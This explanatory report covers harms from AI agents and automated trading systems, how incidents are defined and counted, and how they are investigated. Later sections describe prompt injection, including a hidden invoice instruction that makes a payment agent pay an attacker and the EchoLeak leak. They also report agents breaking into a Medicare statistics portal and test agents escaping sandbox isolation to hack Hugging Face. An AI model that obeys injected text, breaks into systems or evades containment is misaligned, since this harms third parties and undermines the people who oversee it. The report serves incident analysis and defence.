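# Harms from AI agents in healthcare, finance and hiring, and how incidents are reported

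## What counts as an AI agent, a harm and an incident

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending an order to an exchange or a prescription to a pharmacy, with limited human approval of each step. In healthcare, finance and hiring, agents have begun to do work that doctors, traders and recruiters used to do. These fields also use a much larger amount of older software, which scores patients, places trades by rule and filters job applications. Some of these systems have harmed people or lost them money. Regulators, courts, journalists and volunteers keep records of such events, but they disagree about which events to include.

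Sources also disagree on what an agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, says there is no accepted definition and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, requires more. In its *what agentic AI is and does*, an agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, pursues specific goals and adapts to changing inputs. Vendors like to call their products agents, which is a reason to distrust the label. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell the editors of that database, a public archive of reported AI harms, to disregard marketing and look at what the system did. They require evidence of consequential action over several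 steps, such as changing an account or initiating a transaction, and not just access to tools.

An automated decision system scores, ranks or decides cases by rule or model, without planning or using tools as an agent does. A program that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject" is one example, while a recruiting agent might search for candidates, write to them and book the interviews. The distinction is not perfectly clear. A trading program that places orders by a fixed rule acts on the world, but it is a decision system because it does not plan.

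### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels now familiar from self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, defined by the user's role. The user may be an operator who directs everything, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who authorizes risky actions, or an observer who can only watch.

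Three coarser levels are enough for medicine, trading and recruitment. At the lowest level, a tool informs or advises and a person acts. For example, a doctor asks an assistant to pull up a patient's records, reads them and decides on the treatment. At the middle level, the system decides and a person reviews the decision. For example, screening software marks applicants for rejection, and a recruiter confirms or overturns each mark before the letters go out.

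At the top level, the agent acts alone. Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and the state's medical board wants this pilot with the company Doctronic halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*). By October, Utah's experiment also included pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

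A more autonomous system is not necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic used Claude to score groups of similar agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored higher than retrieving patient records for autonomy (7.7 versus 3.2) but lower for risk (2.2 versus 4.4), although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one has a lot if it runs unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. One hospital can therefore use a model only as an adviser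 while another lets the same model act alone, so an investigator learns little from the model's name alone.

The middle step is the hardest to classify. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny. If a recruiter confirms every rejection in two seconds, the software has in practice moved up a step, though nobody decided that it should. The paper therefore grades each incident by the role people actually held when the failure occurred, not the role in the product description.

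### Where the records are thick and where they are thin

The best-documented harms come from automated decision systems. Regulators have reconstructed trading failures, and plaintiffs have challenged insurance denials and job rejections in court. The software in these cases mostly scored, sorted or followed rules. Records on agents built on language models (AI models that generate text and, when given tools, commands) are recent and sparse.

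Two collections from 2026 give an idea of how thin the evidence is. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 onwards, across all industries, in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of them, and in 81 of those a real party suffered a consequence. Wang and colleagues (2026) started from 3,754 records in two public repositories and kept 695, of which they rated 242 as high autonomy. Their criteria were also broad enough to include a smart speaker that played music at full volume at two in the morning. Their cases include one from finance, in which an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, about $106,200, had left the wallet.

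Part of the explanation is where people have used agents. In Anthropic's sample from late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions, and finance for a few percent at most. The sample covers only one provider's traffic and is already old for this field.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts only events in which harm has happened. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of legal protections such as labour rights, or harm to property, communities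 or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an "AI hazard". Experts and officials took over 18 months to agree on the OECD definitions, according to its *Name it to tame it*.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In an example from Atherton and McGregor's guide, a fraudster clones a voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The AI Incident Database classes this as a near harm and therefore as an incident. Under the OECD's wording it is a hazard, because no money was transferred. If a bank saw ten such attempts in a year and its staff stopped nine, there would be ten incidents under the database's definition and one under the OECD's. If better training let the staff stop the tenth as well, the database's total would stay at ten and the OECD's would fall to zero. The database's total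 is more useful for tracking how often criminals try, while the OECD's shows how often they succeed.

Counting near misses as incidents can change totals considerably. In an older sample of 100 records that the AI Incident Database displays, coders marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Adding the near misses to the confirmed harms raises the count by more than a third.

Atherton and McGregor count an averted harm as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented it. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because the safeguard is built in. Under their guide, an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so if a doctor whose approval is part of the workflow catches a wrong dose, a strict reader could call that a built-in safeguard and leave it out. The catches that would show whether human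 review works would then be the most likely to go unrecorded.

A definition of harm needs a lower limit. Atherton and McGregor count physical injury, financial loss, psychological injury, damage to reputation and interference with civil liberties as harms. They exclude ordinary inconvenience, service outages with no serious effect, and failures that occur only in testing. For example, a laboratory finding that a hiring model favours men is evidence of a danger, but an incident occurs only when the model ranks real applicants.

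Other definitions differ from these two. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) still found the scope inconsistent, with statutes adding narrower categories such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident".

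### Developer, deployer, user and affected person

The developer builds the AI model or product, and the deployer, such as a hospital, broker or employer, puts it to use. The user is whoever makes the request, which in Feng and colleagues' scheme may be a person or another AI system. The affected person is the one who experiences the consequences. In hiring, these are often four different parties. A software company sells a screening tool to an employer, a recruiter runs it, and it rejects an applicant who has never used the software and quite possibly doesn't know it exists. A patient who asks a chatbot to renew a prescription is both the user and the affected person.

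The roles matter because they differ in knowledge and control. The developer knows how the model works but may never see the clinic where it is used. The deployer chooses the settings. The user may be able to stop the agent, but an affected person outside the conversation cannot. Wang and colleagues found high-autonomy cases in which the harm reached people who had never used the agent. Databases define these roles a little differently. The AI Incident Database counts anyone who intentionally used the system in the event as a deployer, which includes a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool.

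### Presence and cause

An AI system can be involved in a harm without causing it. Atherton and McGregor give editors a "but-for" question: would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission? Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim, a clerk refuses it, and the policy plainly does not cover the treatment. The claim would have been refused without the software. If the policy does cover the treatment and the clerk just follows the recommendation, the claim probably would not have been refused without the software.

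Headlines often attribute an incident to an AI agent without establishing whether an agent caused it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collects 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It cites a news story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Passing the but-for test does not make the system the only cause, or even the main one. The theft from the trading agent required an agent with authority to move money, but also a thief and a dashboard that the thief could reach. Kumar and colleagues try to capture these differences by recording whether the agent acted, whether the AI system was the target, or whether a person acted on its output. They still marked the role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in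 *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that an incident has a chain of causes, running from the agent's training through its tools and instructions to the final error. Outsiders struggle to find where in that chain the failure occurred because public databases seldom hold the private records that would show it.

### Counts and rates

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by a denominator, the number of uses in which harm could have occurred. A count alone doesn't establish the rate. Ten wrong renewals would be one in a hundred among 1,000 prescriptions, but one in a hundred thousand among a million.

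In the cases where a generative system acted, Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 8% of the records on assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These are percentages of published records, not of uses, so they do not prove that autonomy is dangerous. The researchers say so themselves, although their employer sells agent-security products and might have welcomed that conclusion. The percentages largely reflect who wrote the reports. Of the 83 records on assistants, 76 came from researchers who demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, usually with no victim, compared with 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. The researchers could not know how many agents of either kind ran all year without trouble.

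An incident rate depends on the units chosen for its denominator and numerator. Anthropic's sample consists of 998,481 single actions, so an agent that takes a hundred small steps counts a hundred times as much as one that takes a single large step. For prescriptions, the number of renewals or patients would be a more sensible denominator. In the numerator, Kumar and colleagues count each event once, however many victims it had, and Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. A claims tool that wrongly refuses 5,000 patients could therefore be counted as 1 incident or as 5,000.

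### Kinds of evidence

The available evidence differs mainly in how closely it lets an outsider examine what happened. Official investigators of trading failures can examine events very closely because regulators can demand order records and question staff. An agent's activity log, the stored record of its inputs, outputs and actions, lets an investigator follow a failure step by step, if the developer or deployer kept the log and hands it over. Court files can contain internal documents and sworn testimony, but early in a case they contain mostly one side's allegations.

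Injury registers collect adverse event reports, which notify health regulators that a patient was hurt or a device malfunctioned. These reports are often short and rarely establish the cause. In controlled tests, researchers choose the inputs and can see all the outputs, but no real patients or applicants are involved. Pilot programmes can provide the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate how often harm occurs, if the companies and agencies that run them publish it. Incident databases cover every industry and country, but they are the least direct source because their editors get most of their information from the news.

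## Official investigations of automated trading failures

Some of the most detailed records of harm from software come from share trading, where exchanges record the time of every order, often to the millisecond. Regulators investigated three well-known failures, from 2010, 2012 and 2022, using such records and their power to question the firms. The programs involved were automated decision systems, but like today's AI agents, they had the authority to act without approval of each step.

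The failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup each started inside the firm itself, and investigators found the fault. The Flash Crash involved many firms' programs reacting to one another, and researchers have disputed the regulators' account of its cause.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the failure to decisions about old code made over the previous nine years. Its findings are in the settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

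The program, SMARS, was a router that took in a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. An older function inside SMARS, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares as the child orders went through and stopped the process when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. They did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

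In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function handles an order. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

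Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails concerned a different batch of orders, intended for trading before the opening, but the same faulty installation had caused the error.

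When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached SMARS.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

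Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

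Market data was enough to show that something was badly wrong in 154 stocks that morning, but the SEC needed Knight's own files to connect those trades to a counter the firm had moved in 2005. The files also let the SEC identify the points at which Knight could have prevented the failure: a test in 2005, a second check of the installation, or a system that required someone to act on the emails.

However, Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings, and no court tested them. The SEC was also enforcing a particular rule, which gave it a reason to focus on the controls that the rule required.

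### The rule that Knight broke

That rule, the Market Access Rule, is older than the Knight failure. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, the agency proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. Most of the requirements applied from July 2011.

The rule covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. Their systems must check orders before sending them and block any that would put a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders with a clearly wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

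Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. When the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC did not count the limit as a control under the rule, because the rule requires a check before an order goes out.

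Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and judged them good enough. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that fault but did not look for others like it.

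Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's loss from the error. Such a fine probably added little to the deterrent effect of the loss itself, so the rule is useful mainly if it gets brokers to install working limits in advance.

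The SEC rule does not tell brokers how high to set those limits. SEC staff answered common questions about the rule in April 2014 and, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, left the threshold to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". A limit can therefore work as designed but be too high to catch an error, as happened at Citigroup in London in 2022, under UK rules.

### Citigroup, May 2022

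On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated the event. The FCA oversees the conduct of financial firms and markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of the largest firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) came out on the same day, two years after the event.

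The trader checked the size of the basket, but the feed for the index price was down and the system substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A warning box then appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once by clicking "Override soft warnings", without reading to the end. The message at the bottom of the list was for a soft block with a $100 million threshold for the value of the whole basket. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

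Traders on that desk may have been in the habit of dismissing the pop-up. After a smaller incident in November 2020, one of them explained that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year Citigroup's internal auditors also found that nobody was monitoring how traders in its European business overrode soft blocks.

A final confirmation box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A person had approved the basket at every stage, but this nominal review caught nothing until the selling had begun.

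Automatic controls caught much more, as the FCA's figures show:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares, partly because the trading program was spreading the sales over the day and the trader cancelled the basket after about 14 minutes. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million.

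The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. This conclusion is firmer than the SEC's about Knight, and good evidence supported it. Citigroup's own New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion, about a hundredth of the size of the London basket. London had no such block, but it had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each single-stock order. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, and most of the orders passed. Citigroup cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million three days after the incident, and eight days later it installed the $4 billion block on baskets.

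Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The bank had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed the change. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

The staff responsible for monitoring also failed to respond in time. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were busy calling other desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

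The PRA went back further, to 2018, and found that supervisors had repeatedly told the bank its trading controls were weak. In an earlier incident similar to Knight's, Citigroup's technicians switched off a check on its order router in January 2021 that duplicated a check elsewhere. A software bug also switched off other controls, including the one that detected duplicate orders. That May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The monitoring team received no warning because the control that would have sent one was off. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

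The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Unlike Knight's penalty, the combined fines exceeded the trading loss.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the drop. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

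Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated the market events of May 6, 2010, and released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages.

According to the regulators, at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed.

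High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, were among the first to buy, but they soon sold again, often to one another. These trades added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute was to sell 900. If high-frequency traders raised the volume to 20,000 by passing the same contracts around, the target rose to 1,800, even though no additional buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and simultaneously sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market.

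By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, under 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling for a while. In twenty minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Many of these trades filled orders from retail investors.

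Kirilenko and colleagues had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and they used records that identified the account behind every trade. They compared the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the other intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. The crash could therefore have happened without any program malfunctioning. Unlike Knight's router, which did something its owner did not intend, the fund's program followed its instruction exactly, but the instruction was a bad one for a volatile market.

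### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the market involved, contested the regulators' report, and Fortune (2016) describes wide criticism of the report's conclusion. Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015), one of the regulators, also accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders.

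Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, a few steps above the best asking price. It moved the orders as the price moved, so that other traders could see them but would hardly ever buy from them. In November 2016 Sarao admitted the allegations. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports the court's finding that, on the day of the crash, his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and that they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the market. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

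Sarao's admission is weaker evidence about the crash than it looks, because he knew what he had done but not how other firms' programs had responded. The court found that his orders contributed to an imbalance between sellers and buyers, and it cited the regulators' preliminary finding that this imbalance had contributed to the market's loss of liquidity. He had also cancelled the program's orders by 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. The orders could already have driven buyers away by then, but any explanation of the crash that relies on them has to account for this gap.

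Before Sarao's admission, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the theory that he had caused the crash in *The Flash Crash* (2016). They bought the exchange's records of orders and completed trades, timed to the millisecond, and checked on a number of days whether large orders far from the current price affected later prices. They found almost no relationship. They considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and found that the data fitted the regulators' original explanation of a large and clumsy sale in an unsettled market. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

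Aldrich and colleagues also described a delay that the other accounts had not covered. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, or the delay may just have been a result of the rush of trading. The researchers called these observations preliminary.

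Another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, examines the links between markets. Normally, when a share or fund is cheaper in one market than in another, traders buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which brings the prices together. The paper found signs that this had broken down, so that a large seller in one market had to rely on the buyers in that market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the first stocks to show the breakdown were also the first to crash. The breakdown is compatible with the regulators' account because it explains why one fund's sale could have had such a large effect.

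The evidence favours the large sale as the trigger, with Sarao as at most a minor contributor. However, Aldrich and colleagues concede that Sarao's orders could have mattered if some firm's program responded to large orders far from the current price by withdrawing from the market. They cannot rule this out because the order records show what each program sent to the exchange but not the rules it followed, which researchers cannot access.

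## How incidents involving AI agents are investigated

Investigators can use an exchange's order records to establish what a trading program did, and read the program's code to find out why. An AI agent built on a language model has no comparable set of rules to read. Its behaviour depends on its training, the instructions and documents it receives and the tools it can use, and it may respond differently if given the same request again. However, many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a kind of evidence that Knight's router did not produce.

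In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a method for investigating incidents involving AI agents. A series of failures at AI companies in 2026 showed how much of the method investigators can apply.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their method comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through supervision to the airline's decisions.

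System factors are part of the agent wherever it runs. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped it, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and its scaffolding (ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include a vague or impossible task, a tool with more access than the job needs, and a web page containing false information.

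Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors, which are mistakes visible in an agent's behaviour, into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. An agent that renews prescriptions might overlook an allergy in the patient's record (observation), or read the entry without connecting it to the drug (understanding). It might make the connection and renew the drug anyway (decision-making), or choose a safe drug but send the order to the wrong pharmacy (execution). The researchers use these terms to describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.

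A single failure can have causes from all three groups, and some causes fit more than one group. The grouping is useful mainly because different groups need different repairs. For example, a developer can fix a fault in the scaffolding for every customer, while a hospital can restrict what the agent may do with the hospital's records.

Even a developer may be unable to identify a system factor with confidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem, but it could not be certain.

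### What to record and how long to keep it

To test these possible causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The logs should cover the model and every other component, such as a filter that scans incoming emails. They should contain inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions, timestamps, and anonymised user and session identifiers.

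The documentation should identify the exact version of the system and list recent changes to it. Investigators may also need access to that version, with the same settings, to reproduce the failure. They need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access to it, and what state the tool was in before and after the agent used it. For instance, if an agent ordered the wrong drug, the contents of the order form before the agent's last step could show whether the agent or the pharmacy's software had filled in the drug's name.

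Ezell and colleagues suggest that the incident report include only a redacted log, the exact version and a basic description of the tools, because logs can contain personal information and documentation can contain trade secrets. The developer and deployer would keep the rest of this information and give it to investigators on request.

Investigators can use an agent's logs only if the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for nothing to be stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They recommend a longer initial period where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial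 decisions or can use someone's accounts.

### A payment made on a hidden instruction

Suppose a dental clinic uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. An attacker sends an invoice with a false notice, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks. The agent pays £8,000 into the attacker's account. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

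An investigator would start with the log of the model's inputs, to confirm that the hidden line in the email reached the model. The scaffolding's log would show whether a filter had checked the email, and the change log would show whether someone had recently altered the filter. The bank tool's settings would show whether the agent could pay a new account without a person's approval.

The agent's written reasoning might then help show whether it mistook the line for an instruction from the clinic, or noted that the line looked suspicious and paid anyway. The first is a failure to understand where the text came from, and the second is a failure in the agent's decision. The investigator should be cautious, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

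The investigator could get stronger evidence by replaying the incident, running the same version of the agent on the email ten times with the hidden line and ten times without it. If the agent paid the attacker nine times with the line and never without it, the line was almost certainly the trigger. The investigator could then block payments to new accounts and repeat the test. With that block in place, the clinic would keep its money even if the hidden line still misled the model.

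If the clinic noticed the missing £8,000 only when it checked its accounts at the end of the quarter, a log kept for only 30 days would already be gone.

Ezell and colleagues had much less information when they applied the framework to EchoLeak, a real weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outside researchers found the weakness, and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious email nor the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied. They therefore could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

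### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented investigations of 2026 concern agents that AI developers used internally. None of the agents was a healthcare product, but one broke into a health agency's system.

OpenAI had asked that agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

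| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
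| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have done this. After documenting the breach, OpenAI took another four weeks to notify the agency. It sent the notice at 2:42 a.m. to an address meant for tips from the public, and the staff, who checked that inbox once a day, found it almost 36 hours later.

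OpenAI told the agency what was in the agent's records. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Services Australia could check the weakness in its own portal, but OpenAI, the company responsible for the agent, had the fullest record of its reasoning and actions.

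Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

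The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then led a rapid review. Its partners included the national cyber security coordinator, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government released 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted them all, but at first withheld the findings.

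PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which suited deliberate attacks and did not help staff recognise this new kind of incident. The review focused mainly on the government's preparedness, so it is better evidence about the slow notification than about why the agent broke in.

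### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both barriers through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

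OpenAI investigated with outside lawyers and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Staff had received warnings, as at Knight and Citigroup. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

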